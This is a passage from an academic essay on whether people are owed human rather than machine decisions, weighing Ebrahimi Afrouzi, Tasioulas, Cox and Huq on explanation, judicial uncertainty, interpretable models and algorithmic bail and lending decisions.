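A more ambitious version of the argument grants that machines may become as good as people at both deciding and writing. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines two creatures that take over the work of human judges by predicting, word for word, what a human judge would have written. The Martian knows the position of every particle in the universe and uses physics to predict the ink marks on the page. The syntax monster predicts the text from statistical patterns in earlier texts.

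Suppose the page orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian's honest answer is that, given how the particles were arranged, the court's printer would have produced this order if a human had been judging. That explains the order but gives Tom no reason to pay. The page contains excellent legal reasons, but the Martian reproduced them as ink marks and did not decide the case because of them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that any AI judge built on today's data-driven methods is in the same position, however accurate it becomes, because it works from correlations.

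The argument doesn't depend on the machine being opaque. Even if engineers could identify every correlation in it, Tom's question would still lack the right kind of answer. The standard is also easy for humans to meet. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, because "there is a rule that requires this" is at least an attempt at justification. An economist's forecast doesn't have to meet it, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi has no objection to replacing the economist with a machine.

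The argument responds to the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who proposed judging AI judges by whether their opinions persuade expert readers. Volokh asked the machine only for reasons that support its decision, and deliberately not for an explanation of how it reached that decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that many disputes have no single right answer until a court gives one. The losing side has reason to accept the answer partly because it came from a process that decides cases on reasons. A persuasive opinion added afterwards can't provide that reason for acceptance, just as it couldn't if the case had been decided by a coin toss. A human could review each case afresh to check that the reasons hold up, but then the machine would have saved no work.

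Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, reaches a similar view by considering what officials must do to follow the law. A decision can conform to a rule without anyone having applied it. Lex Machina, for example, is a program that predicts the outcome of American patent suits from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claims. A court that simply adopted its predictions might often reach the legally correct result, but the law would not be its reason for doing so. Tasioulas adds that a machine's legal justification must have helped to cause the decision, rather than being composed afterwards to fit it.

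Ebrahimi Afrouzi extends the argument to loans, where it looks weaker. One objection is that the argument would also rule out breathalysers and traffic lights. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that these devices make no demands of anyone. The law demands that drivers stop, and the light is only part of that demand. A bank can say the same of its model, which supplies an estimate of 12 percent, much as an economist supplies a forecast. The bank's staff wrote the rule that refuses anyone above 10 percent, so the refusal rests on a rule that people made and can defend. The argument applies better to a machine that decides what someone owes or deserves than to one that supplies a number for a human rule.

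Juries are a harder case, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits. They give no reasons, and twelve jurors may have twelve different ones. One possible reply is that juries settle questions of fact, for which correlations are a good basis. But then an AI juror would also be acceptable, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks may not be so terrible. Another reply is that each juror votes for a reason, even if the verdict as a whole has none. If no reply works, the argument may have to be confined to trials without juries.

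The main dispute is whether "it works from correlations" describes a machine at the right level. A human judge's brain works by electrical and chemical signals, which are no more a reason for Tom to pay than the Martian's particles are. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that conscious reasoning cannot be reduced to the activity of neurons, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to that of its circuits. Many philosophers would dispute this contrast. Those who deny that the mind reduces to the brain have often used software as their model, because the same program can run on quite different hardware. If a language model writes out an analysis of a statute before it rules, and a different analysis would have led it to a different ruling, someone could describe it as deciding on the basis of the statute. To reject that description, Ebrahimi Afrouzi needs to explain why machines, but not people, should be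 described at the lower level.

Tasioulas has a further argument that doesn't depend on this. A judge commits to a ruling and can be held to account for it by the person it affects. The designers of an AI judge are answerable too, but for the system in general, and they may never have foreseen the ruling in Tom's case. This would be true even of an old-fashioned program whose rules anyone could read. Tasioulas also values the exchange between a judge and the parties, in which each side responds to the other's reasons. He compares it with the contrast in Plato's *Laws* between doctors who issue prescriptions and hurry off to the next patient and doctors who discuss the illness and prescribe nothing until the patient agrees. He concedes that such losses might be worth accepting for faster or more consistent justice, and would weigh them separately for each proposed use.

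### Does the conclusion follow?

The argument from explanation recommends human deciders over machines, so it fails if people can't give aligned explanations either, however badly machines do. Cox raises this objection about conscientious judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says a similar objection "proves too much", because showing that human rulings also lack reasons would discredit human courts without vindicating AI ones. That is a fair defence of a minimum standard that every judge must meet, but it doesn't support moving decisions from machines to people on the ground that people explain themselves better. Tasioulas replies more modestly that human judging at least offers the possibility of a properly reasoned decision, even when actual judges fall short. Defenders could also weaken premise 3 and claim only that humans give aligned explanations more often than machines do, but they would then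 need evidence of how often each succeeds.

Premise 2 depends on the state of technology. Cox notes that Huq dismissed automated judging as "fanciful" in 2020, only five years before the study of Shenzhen's judges appeared. The machines able to make a given decision change from decade to decade, as do the methods for explaining them. Cox leaves open whether better methods will make machines' operative reasons plain. If they do, a right to a human decision that rests only on premise 2 will lapse. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument avoids this risk, but only by relying on the disputed claim about correlations.

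A larger gap is that premise 2 may already be false for many decisions, because some capable machines are not opaque. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to build models that people can understand from the start, rather than explain opaque ones afterwards. Babic and Cohen call a model interpretable if an ordinary person can understand how each input contributes to the result. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree, ranging from a two-input weighted sum to a network with millions of weights, and doubt that anyone can draw an exact boundary.

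Suppose the bank scores applicants with a weighted sum of income, debts and missed payments, and sends the applicant the weights. The reasons in its letter are then the ones that produced her score, and she can see how they relate to repaying a loan. She can check the arithmetic, correct a wrong entry and work out how much debt she would have to clear. This is an aligned explanation, even though no human looked at her file. A loan officer who relied on an overall impression of her application might struggle to explain the decision as well. For a decision like this, the duty to explain supports a rule about which models banks may use but gives no reason to involve a human decisionmaker.

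Interpretable models of this kind can be less accurate. In the law school example, the interpretable model made three extra mistakes among 150 students. Rudin and Joanna Radin suggest that this loss of accuracy is often avoidable in another 2019 article, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* Rudin has also worked with Jiaming Zeng and Berk Ustun on interpretable models that predict reoffending, the task for which American courts have used the secret COMPAS scores. In other settings, the loss may be real. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) uses an economic model of a regulator who oversees a lender or other user of algorithms. It finds that allowing only fully transparent algorithms is inefficient if complex ones perform sufficiently better and the user's aims are not too far from the regulator's.

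How much accuracy to give up for an explanation depends on why people want one. Price (2025) reviews Babic and Cohen's article in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*. Price would insist on understanding the decision where procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake, and cites American credit-reporting law as an example. For many medical systems, Price thinks people might reasonably prefer better performance to an explanation. A patient has less need to know how a machine read a scan, if it read it correctly, than a defendant has to know why a court ruled as it did.

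Ebrahimi Afrouzi and Tasioulas would not accept an interpretable judge. A table that ruled against Tom because defendants with his kind of lawyer usually lose would be easy to read but would give him no legal reason to pay. Tom would then have a complete explanation, so his complaint would be that the court decided for the wrong kind of reason, or that nobody had taken responsibility for the ruling. Those may be better arguments for human judges than the argument from explanation, but they need their own defence, because a person can plan around a readable table and contest its entries even if no human decided the case.

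The argument from explanation now applies only to decisions for which people are owed an aligned explanation and no interpretable model is good enough. Cox describes a dilemma for developers in such cases, where a system simple enough to explain its decisions isn't sophisticated enough for a court's work, but those that seem sophisticated enough can't explain theirs. The argument mostly doesn't apply to consumer credit, and it may not apply to predictions of reoffending. It does apply to an appeal over the meaning of a disputed statute, because nobody knows how to reduce that task to a short list of inputs and weights.

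## The objection that careful judges do not state their real reasons

A conscientious judge hearing an appeal over a disputed statute may read every precedent and still not know how to rule. Cox uses this kind of doubt to attack premise 3, the claim that humans can give aligned explanations. Most critics of premise 3 point to human failings, such as hidden bias and poor knowledge of one's own motives. Cox's judge has neither failing. He has respectable reasons, knows what they are, and wants only to do what a judge should, but his opinion will still leave out the reasons that settled the case.

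### Not knowing what one ought to do

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that would remain even if one knew all the facts. Cox gives the example of a self-driving car that must hit either one person or five. With better sensors, the car could predict everyone's injuries, but the engineers would still have to decide whether it should turn.

A judge can be in the same position. She may believe that courts should follow a statute's wording, yet have doubts because able colleagues look to its purpose. If the evidence about a fact is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. No similar rule applies when a judge is evenly divided about what her job requires.

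The argument rests on three assumptions, which Cox (2023) first defended in *The Uncertain Judge*. The first is that people can coherently criticise a judge's decision, so there is something the judge ought to have done. The second is that a conscientious judge tries to do it. The third is that judges behave rationally, or at least should. These assumptions don't favour any school of legal thought. Someone who thinks judges should only "call balls and strikes" has a view about what judges ought to do, and so does someone who would give them wide but limited discretion. Cox calls a full theory of what a judge ought to do, all things considered, a "jurisprudence".

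### *Primo v. Turner*

Cox invents a case to show how the problem arises. Turner, a cybersecurity researcher, is in a coffee shop when she sees an empty self-driving car careering towards a busy intersection, where a van full of law students has broken down. She knows how to hack the car and make it pull over, but only to the right, where a cyclist named Primo is riding. She does so, and the car hits Primo, but the people in the intersection are safe. Primo sues her for battery, and Turner asks Judge Hugh Mann to dismiss the case, arguing that she acted out of necessity.

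The case law on public necessity, a defence for people who do harm to avert a public danger, is sparse and inconsistent. Judge Mann divides his confidence equally between two theories. According to Theory 1, the law must not let anyone use another person's body as a mere means of saving others, so Primo can recover damages. According to Theory 2, the law plainly makes public necessity a complete defence, so Turner owes nothing. Under each theory, the other's ruling is an obvious and serious mistake.

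| Ruling | Theory 1 (confidence 0.5) | Theory 2 (confidence 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Primo wins, because the defence fails when someone uses a person as a mere means | Right (1) | Obviously wrong (0) | 0.5 |
| B: Turner wins, because public necessity is a complete defence | Obviously wrong (0) | Right (1) | 0.5 |
| B*: Turner wins for the same reason, which the judge chose by flipping a coin | Obviously wrong (0) | Obviously wrong (0) | 0 |

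Cox's table has only the words "right" and "wrong". The scores, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, are added here as an illustration. A ruling's expected value is the sum of its scores under each theory, each multiplied by the judge's confidence in that theory. For ruling A this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and ruling B has the same value. Judge Mann has no reason to prefer either, so he can rationally flip a coin. The coin lands tails, and he issues ruling B with an opinion explaining that public necessity is a complete defence.

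If Judge Mann admitted in his opinion that he used a coin, he would be issuing a different ruling, B*. On both theories the case has a clear answer, so an opinion that says it could have gone either way is wrong. Judge Mann therefore knows that B* is wrong, even though he doesn't know which ruling is right. Because he wants to do the right thing, he leaves out the coin, and Primo reads an opinion that never mentions what tipped the case against him.

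Instead of flipping a coin, Judge Mann could break the tie by asking which party can better bear the loss, and rule against Primo because Primo has good health insurance. He couldn't state that reason either, because on Theory 1 it would imply that people may use others' bodies as long as the victims are well insured, and on Theory 2 insurance is irrelevant to the defence. Some legal scholars recommend tie-breakers of roughly this kind for hard constitutional cases. One of them, Aaron Tang, argues that the Supreme Court already tends to rule against the side that could more easily avoid the harm of losing.

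### Unequal confidence

Judges are rarely split evenly between theories, so Cox (2025), in *Super-Dicta*, works through a copyright case in which the judge, Aidos, clearly favours one of three theories. A software company has sued a rival for copying its menu commands ("Copy", "Print", "Quit"), which let customers switch products without learning new ones. The company won at trial, and the rival has appealed. Judge Aidos can uphold the judgment (ruling A), reverse it because copyright doesn't cover such commands (ruling B), or reverse it because the copying was fair use, an exception that permits some copying (ruling C). Here, each ruling gets a score from 0 to 10 under each theory for how good it is, instead of being simply right or wrong.

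| Ruling | Theory 1 (0.7) | Theory 2 (0.2) | Theory 3 (0.1) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: commands protected, no fair use | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| B: commands not protected | 10 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| C: fair use | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8.1 |

Judge Aidos thinks Theory 1 is 70 percent likely to be correct, and Theory 1 rates ruling B highest. But if she maximises the expected rating, she issues ruling C, because Theory 1 rates C nearly as high as B and the other two theories rate it well above B. Only Theory 2 ranks C first, so she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that C is the best ruling available. Her written opinion states that the copying was fair use but leaves out the calculation. The result was so close that moving two percentage points of her confidence from Theory 2 to Theory 1 would have made B the winner, by 8.1 to 8.06.

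Cox calls the reasons Judge Aidos leaves out of her opinion "super-dicta". Dicta are remarks in an opinion that don't decide the case and don't bind later courts. Judge Aidos's private calculation doesn't bind anyone either, but it did decide the case, and another method might have led her to a different ruling. Cox also has her try a rule that Charles Barzun and Michael Gilbert proposed for hard constitutional cases, to rule against whichever party could more easily have avoided the conflict, and this leads her to ruling B. The rival wins under both methods, but later software companies would be subject to different law, and nobody reading the opinion could tell which method she had used or criticise it.

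Cox doesn't recommend either method and thinks that nobody yet knows the rational way to handle normative uncertainty. One difficulty is that different theories may not rate rulings on a common scale. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that judges shouldn't always follow their favourite theory. Suppose a judge is 80 percent sure of a theory on which two rulings are equally good, and one of them is wrong on the only other theory she takes seriously. She would be foolish to issue that ruling when the other is acceptable on both theories.

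### Whether candour has to fail

Judge Mann stays silent because B* is wholly unacceptable under both theories. A theory of judging might instead treat an admission of doubt as a small fault. Cox tests this in another version of the copyright case, where the judge has 45, 30 and 25 percent confidence in three theories. The plain fair-use ruling has an expected rating of 9.1. An opinion saying only that fair use is "more likely" can score higher only if it rates highly under all three theories. If it rates 7 under the leading theory, even near-perfect ratings under the other two can't raise its expected rating above 8.65.

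Those figures would change if the judge took seriously a theory that valued candour. Suppose Judge Mann had 0.3 confidence in each of the first two theories and 0.4 in a third, on which the law of necessity is unsettled and a judge should say so and explain how he broke the tie. If he scores rulings as simply right or wrong, an open tie-break is worth 0.4, while A and B are worth 0.3 each. Cox replies that theories of judging can't be adapted to fit every case, so judges will sometimes face one in which no plausible theory recommends candour. That shows the problem exists, but not that it is common.

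Cox also argues that a candid opinion misstates the judge's reasoning even when candour has the highest expected rating. Suppose the judge publishes her confidence in each theory and her calculation, and concludes that the fair-use ruling has the highest expected rating. If that is true, she should have issued the plain fair-use opinion. If she was right to issue the candid one, then it had the highest rating and her stated conclusion is false. The logic is sound, but the inaccuracy is very small. The parties would know what she doubted, how much, and how she got from her doubts to a result. They would lack only her reason for publishing all this, which few litigants would want.

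The effect on later cases is a more serious problem. A candid opinion creates a rule that depends on how sure one judge was on one day, and she can't control how other courts use it. In 1964 Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote, "I know it when I see it." In 2013 a federal court in New York applied the line to racism and said it had not seen any in the case before it. Cox concludes that an uncertain judge can write a transparent opinion or an objective one, but not both.

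This supports a claim about many hard cases, but not all. Cox concedes that the discussion "falls far short of offering proof" that candour is always self-defeating. An early abstract of *Hardwiring Hercules?* said that uncertain judges "will have difficulty" giving the explanation people demand of machines, while the published abstract says they "will not generally" give it. The earlier wording fits the argument better.

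### The dispute over sincerity

Cox doesn't blame Judge Mann for his silence, and says the argument holds whether or not judges may conceal their reasons. Legal scholars disagree about whether they may. Micah Schwartzman argued in *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) that judges should give their actual reasons so that the public can scrutinise them. Mathilde Cohen argued against requiring this in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010). The case against requiring sincerity has some appeal in law, because anyone can test a legal argument without knowing whether its author believes it. In 1990, Scott Altman took an intermediate position, suggesting that judges should perhaps be "candid but not introspective".

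If Cohen is right, judges don't owe anyone an aligned explanation. Premise 1 then fails for judicial decisions, where the case for it looked strongest, and defenders of the argument would have to explain why machine decisions require an aligned explanation when judges' decisions don't.

If Schwartzman is right, Cox's argument is also in some difficulty, because a correct theory of judging would have to include a duty of sincerity. Ruling B could then be right under Theory 2 only if the judge believed what was in it. If the judge had flipped a coin, B would be wrong under both theories, as B* is, and silence would no longer be the obvious choice. The table in *Primo v. Turner* avoids this problem by rating each ruling as a text, regardless of what led the judge to issue it. So the argument depends to some extent on whether judges may conceal their reasons.

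Schwartzman would not welcome B* either. In a 2023 article, James Nelson and Schwartzman objected to deciding cases by chance because it "does not track reasons". A defender of sincerity would presumably want Judge Mann to find a tie-breaker he could state in public.

### Reasons that a judge half believes

Judge Mann thinks there is an even chance that public necessity is a complete defence, and that may still be one of his operative reasons for ruling in Turner's favour. He included ruling B in the coin toss only because he took that reason seriously. If he had thought it worthless, Primo would have won. Judge Mann has therefore told part of the truth, unlike the judge who objected to a litigant's clothes but falsely gave a statute as the reason.

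Cox partly accepts this objection. If judges always followed the theory they thought most likely to be correct, their unstated reason would be "this is probably right", which readers should assume about any opinion. The omission matters more when something else settles the case. Suppose Primo lost because he was well insured. The law of necessity made ruling B a candidate, but the judge chose it because of the insurance. The loan applicant would have a similar complaint if her income brought her close to the bank's cut-off and her changes of address pushed her over it, but the letter mentioned only her income.

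Even in that case, Judge Mann differs from an inscrutable network because he knows what broke the tie and could tell someone. Historians have learned from drafts and private papers about the doubts of the Justices who decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in American schools. An investigator who suspected a bribe could question Judge Mann under oath. Being able to discover a judge's real reasons matters for holding judges to account, but Primo still doesn't learn what broke the tie when he reads the opinion, and premise 3 is about what the person affected receives.

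### Easy cases

A defender could accept this for hard cases but reply that most cases are easy. Cox answers that people most need an explanation when a case is hard, and that machines can now write plausible opinions in hard cases too. Volokh proposed comparing a machine with the ordinary person it would replace, not with the best judge. Anyone who rejects a machine's opinion because it is disconnected from the reasons that actually produced the decision has to explain why a similar gap is acceptable in a judge's opinion.

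The other answer is that even in an easy case, a judge's opinion can't reveal which theory she follows, because a case is easy for her when all the theories she takes seriously recommend the same ruling. She might be following a bad theory that happens to give the right result this time. Engineers have the same worry about a machine that performs well in tests, since its behaviour may fit several objectives, including some they would never accept. Cox concludes that in easy cases, too, human explanations lack the depth that people demand of machines.

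This requires more than an aligned explanation as Cox defines it. If a judge dismisses a claim because the claimant sued two years after the deadline, and says so, her stated reason is her operative reason, whatever she believes about how to read a constitution. The claimant can check the dates and knows why the claim failed. A claimant judged by an inscrutable model has no such assurance, even when the model's answer is obviously correct. People can reasonably worry about how future cases will be decided, but they can have that worry even about a judge who has explained herself perfectly. In easy cases, judges who report their reasons accurately keep an advantage over opaque machines.

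How much this limits the objection depends on how often judges are in serious doubt, which nobody has measured. Cox notes that lawyers with very different theories agree on many cases. In a 2019 study, James Macleod found only 2.43 expressions of uncertainty per 10,000 words of judicial opinions. Cox argues that rational judges would write confidently however much they doubted, so the low figure doesn't show that doubt is rare. But judges without doubts would write the same way, so the figure doesn't support Cox's view either.

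### Loan officers and benefits clerks

*Super-Dicta* deals with common-law judges, whose opinions become precedents, and Cox leaves open whether the argument applies even to courts that don't create precedents. It seems to apply much less to a benefits clerk. Suppose the rules stop payments to anyone who fails to cooperate, and a clerk can't decide whether one missed signature counts. The clerk can ask a supervisor, and the agency can settle the question for everyone with a written instruction. *Inescapable Uncertainty and the Judicial Role* (Jiménez 2022), a review of Cox's earlier article, suggests that institutions could reduce judges' uncertainty in a similar way, by limiting the theories they may choose from. An agency has far more power to limit its clerks in this way than a legal system has to limit its judges.

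Clerks and loan officers also have less to lose than judges by being candid. A loan officer could write, "I wasn't sure whether to count your bonus as income, and I left it out because you have received it only once." The letter changes no law, and no theory of banking makes it obviously wrong. The applicant learns what decided her case and what would help next time. Cox's argument doesn't depend on whether officials know their own reasons well enough to write such letters, which is a question for psychology.

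The objection is therefore strongest for disputed questions of law. The argument from explanation is stronger in ordinary court cases where the evidence is too varied for a scorecard but the judge has little doubt about the law.

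## The objection that people are owed a better decision, not a human one

Someone who explains a decision honestly may still have decided badly. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that predicted which water pipes were defective. People went back to choosing which pipes to check, and they found defective ones far less often. A household with a defective pipe would presumably have preferred the tool, even if no one could explain its predictions.

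According to the better decision argument, people are owed the better decision available, whether a human or a machine makes it. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision*, which examines government decisions about individuals, makes this argument most fully. In The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese recast Huq's conclusion as a right to a better decision. People who make this argument can accept that a machine's reasons are hidden. They can treat an explanation as one good among several, and hold that a large enough gain in accuracy would outweigh it.

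### Decisions that come without reasons

Huq begins by pointing out that officials often give no reasons for their decisions. Police stop people in the street, trial judges reject objections to evidence, and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, typically without saying why. Legislatures change people's lives by statute without justifying the change, and the members who vote for a clause may not agree on what it means. In Huq's view, a state that had to give adequate reasons for everything would be too overburdened to perform its basic duties.

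Street stops are an awkward example of unexplained human decisions. An American police officer may stop someone without announcing a reason but may not act on a "mere hunch", so the officer must have a reason and be able to give it if a court asks. With an inscrutable model, there may be no one who can give the reason for its output. Refusals to hear an appeal are a better example, because the losing party can't demand a reason, even later.

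Huq considers a narrower claim, that the state needs sound reasons at least when it coerces people or decides their benefits, and replies that machine decisions do rest on reasons. Huq also doubts that machines are harder to understand than people. Nobody can see into another person's mind, but people can still predict and question one another, and courts have elaborate rules for testing testimony. Investigators can likewise vary a machine's inputs and watch its output, or require its developers to keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

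### Reasons settled before the case

Huq calls the apparent lack of reasons in machine decisions "something of an optical illusion". The bank's developers had reasons for the choices that went into its model, though they made all those choices before the applicant applied for a loan. The choices commit the bank to a general policy, and Schauer valued stated reasons because they create this kind of commitment. Huq adds that reasons fixed in code may be harder to manipulate afterwards than those in a court's judgment.

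Huq therefore sees the dispute as being about "the timing, and not the sheer fact" of human involvement. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and standards. Under a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, drivers know in advance what the law requires, while under an order to drive reasonably, a court decides afterward what the law required. Someone who insists on a human decision wants a person to exercise judgment after the machine has classified her.

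The comparison with a speed limit fails because the model's rule came from training. Legislators chose a limit of 50 and can defend it, but nobody at the bank chose the rule that treated three changes of address as a sign of higher risk. The developers can give good reasons for adopting the model and still be unable to explain this refusal. Their reasons may satisfy a citizen who wants a public justification of the lending system, but not an applicant who is owed an aligned explanation.

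### What a human reviewer adds

Huq also argues that a person who steps in after the machine will often make things worse. The federal sentencing guidelines were, in effect, a very simple algorithm that American judges had to follow until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply and in some places almost doubled, and some studies found wider racial gaps. Huq also cites studies finding that when probation officers overrode a statistical risk score, the predictions became less accurate overall.

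Limiting review to people denied by the machine would not solve the problem. Wealth or education may determine who appeals, and a reviewer can't easily tell honest appeals from dishonest ones. A wrongly granted benefit may take money from someone who needs it, and a defendant released by mistake may commit a violent crime. In many cases the law also fixes in advance which facts are relevant, so an applicant's further reasons couldn't change the outcome. If the model leaves out something that matters, Huq would add it to the model, which would help everyone in the same position.

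This evidence is about people who replace a machine's prediction with their own, which is a different task from correcting a false record. The Arkansas woman whom a background check had wrongly flagged needed someone to notice that the information was wrong, not an official with better instincts about tenants. A probation officer could be poor at making predictions and still be good at correcting errors like this.

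### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

In place of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. The developers must avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and the system must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense of calibration, which requires only that about 12 percent of the people a model rates at a 12 percent risk of default do default. A person refused by a system that met Huq's requirements would have no claim merely because it got her case wrong. Criminal courts accept a similar risk when they convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that some of the people they convict will be innocent.

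Huq leaves open what due process would require of a machine. If due process requires an explanation of the individual decision, an inscrutable model is not well calibrated, however accurate it is, and Huq has accepted much of the argument from explanation. If it doesn't, a machine can count as better without explaining anything, but someone still has to show that its accuracy makes up for the lost explanation.

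Coglianese leans towards the second view. On this account, American due process is pragmatic and requires different amounts and kinds of explanation for different decisions. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), Coglianese and David Lehr distinguished two meanings of transparency. "Fishbowl" transparency requires the government to disclose fully the information it holds and what it does. "Reasoned" transparency requires it to justify its actions. An agency could justify a model by stating what it predicts, why that goal is lawful, and how well it performed in tests, without publishing every line of code. Coglianese and Lehr thought that agencies could generally satisfy American law in this way. Such a statement is more useful to most people than a list of the model's weights, but it justifies the system as a whole without explaining what drove a particular result.

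### Morally charged judgments

Huq considers machines unsuitable where developers lack good data, or where nothing measurable represents what matters, as critics say of software that grades teachers. Huq also excludes decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". Courts now settle many questions of this kind, so in 2020 the better decision argument did not support replacing most judges.

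Huq gave mainly technical grounds for this exception, saying that machines would be unable to make moral decisions for the foreseeable future. Cox observes that language models can now discuss ethics and write plausible opinions. In 2024 the lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave real briefs to a language model and declared it fit to act as a Supreme Court justice. In 2025 a judge on the District of Columbia's highest court used ChatGPT to check his own sense of what is common knowledge. Cox sees no obvious reason why the better decision argument should not extend to moral questions once machines can handle them competently, unless due process forbids it or the values involved can't be reconciled.

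The exception therefore no longer holds as a claim about ability. A better reason for keeping it is that nobody can check a moral judgment the way a bank checks a prediction, by waiting to see whether a borrower defaults. For example, no later event will show whether public necessity should be a complete defence when someone injures a cyclist to save a van full of students.

Volokh's test of whether a machine's opinions persuade expert readers could stand in for such a check. *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), which proposed the test, requires the machine to match an ordinary judge and calls this standard the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". The standard is fair, since litigants get the judges who are available, not the best ones. But skilled lawyers can write persuasive opinions for both sides of a hard case, so a machine that argues as well as an ordinary judge could still reach the right result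 less often.

### Judging machines by their results

The case for putting results ahead of explanations is much stronger where the results can be checked. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have long treated mood disorders with lithium although it is still uncertain how it works. They had good evidence that both drugs helped. London argues that developers should likewise have to show that a diagnostic system is accurate for a particular use, and that insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate system.

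Elanor Taylor extends this approach to automated decisions in general. People want explanations so they can check whether a system is fair, pursue their own goals, and see whether the system does wider social harm. Opaque systems can't readily supply these explanations, so Taylor proposes to serve the same purposes by evaluating outcomes. In 2020, for example, an automated system in the United Kingdom assigned school grades to replace exams cancelled during the pandemic. It took schools' expected performance into account and gave lower grades to students from weaker schools. An evaluator could find that pattern by comparing grades across schools, without examining how the system had treated any one student. New York City's law on automated hiring already relies partly on audits of outcomes.

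Bail is the standard example of a decision that machines might make better. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), trained a model on past cases from New York City to predict who would fail to return to court. They then simulated letting the model choose whom to release. In the simulation, missed court dates fell by about a quarter with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42 percent fewer defendants without more missed dates.

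Huq also cites a 2016 study in which Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes examined domestic violence cases. About 20 percent of the defendants whom judges released offended again, and the researchers estimated that using a model could cut this to 10 percent.

These studies predate modern language models and used methods designed to make predictions from tables of data. They still seriously challenge the case for keeping bail decisions human for the sake of explanations, since a 42 percent cut would spare thousands of people time in jail. But the New York figures come from a simulation in which everyone follows the model and nothing else changes. Huq finds the bail example ambiguous for this reason, because officials who can aim detention more precisely may not use it less often or more wisely.

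### Decisions that need an explanation whoever makes them

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) agrees with Huq that a decision doesn't require an explanation merely because a machine made it. Companies, campaigners and academics have proposed that AI in general should be "explicable", but Robbins thinks the requirement should depend on the decision. We expect explanations only for decisions that can do serious harm, such as refusing a loan, whether a person or a machine makes them. Requiring all AI to be explicable would also rule out harmless and useful applications, such as accurate weather forecasts from a model nobody can explain.

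Robbins argues that because a loan refusal needs an explanation, the bank should not use opaque machine learning for it, however well the model predicts. Huq would resist this conclusion. Robbins would still let the bank automate the decision with rules written by people. On this view, a system must meet the requirement of explanation before anyone compares its accuracy with that of other systems. This protects the applicant's claim to reasons but, like the case for interpretable models, gives her no claim to a human decisionmaker.

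The "catch" in Robbins's title is an argument that explicable machine learning would be pointless. An explanation lets someone accept or overrule a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that anyone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

This goes too far. A bank may know that income, debts and missed payments are proper grounds for refusing a loan without knowing how much weight to give each. It can learn the weights from its records and then publish them, as with the interpretable models described earlier. People can also recognise an unacceptable reason, such as race, without having a complete list of acceptable ones.

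### Opaque tools in human hands

The simulated gains in the bail study depend on the model's recommendations taking effect, but in practice a person often makes the final decision. In 2016, for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The defendant's outcome then depends on the accuracy of the judge and the score together, which can be lower than that of the score alone.

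Opacity makes it harder to combine a model's estimate with what a person knows. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Suppose a loan officer sees an estimated risk of 12 percent and also knows that the applicant is about to start a better-paid job. The officer should lower the estimate only if the model has not already counted the new job. The officer can check this with a readable scorecard but has to guess with an inscrutable network, so the scorecard might lead to better lending even if it is slightly less accurate.

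People can also trust a machine too much. Huq mentions a 2010 oil pipeline spill in Marshall, Michigan, to which the operators' trust in their automated system may have contributed. As of 2020, however, Huq had found no strong evidence of such complacency with machine learning. Cox cites more recent warnings. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof and colleagues wrote that a hybrid system "can all too easily foster the worst of both worlds", partly because people lose skills they no longer practise. Choi and Schwarcz reported in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2024) that help from an early language model seemed to raise the marks of weaker law students and lower those of the best.

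This doesn't justify removing the machine in every case. If people use an opaque tool badly, an institution could replace it with one they can understand, stop using tools, or let the tool decide alone. Huq's evidence on overrides favours the last option when prediction is all that matters. But anyone who thinks a person must remain responsible for the decision can't choose that option. For them, explaining the tool's output improves the decision as well as informing the person affected.

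### Mistakes that leave no trace

A wrongly refused loan is harder to notice than a painkiller that doesn't relieve a headache or a self-driving car that hits a barrier. The applicant would have repaid the loan, but she never gets the chance to prove it, so Robbins asks how anyone would know to demand an explanation.

The bank doesn't find out either, because it learns whether people default only if it has lent to them. Its records therefore contain no evidence of wrongful refusals, and an audit that compares the model's predictions with known outcomes can't detect them. Bail decisions have the same problem, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues tried to get around this by using the fact that some judges release many more defendants than others. A bank could lend to a random sample of the people its model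 rejects and see how many repay. But few banks would welcome the losses, and it would be hard to justify an agency withdrawing medical care at random to test its decisions.

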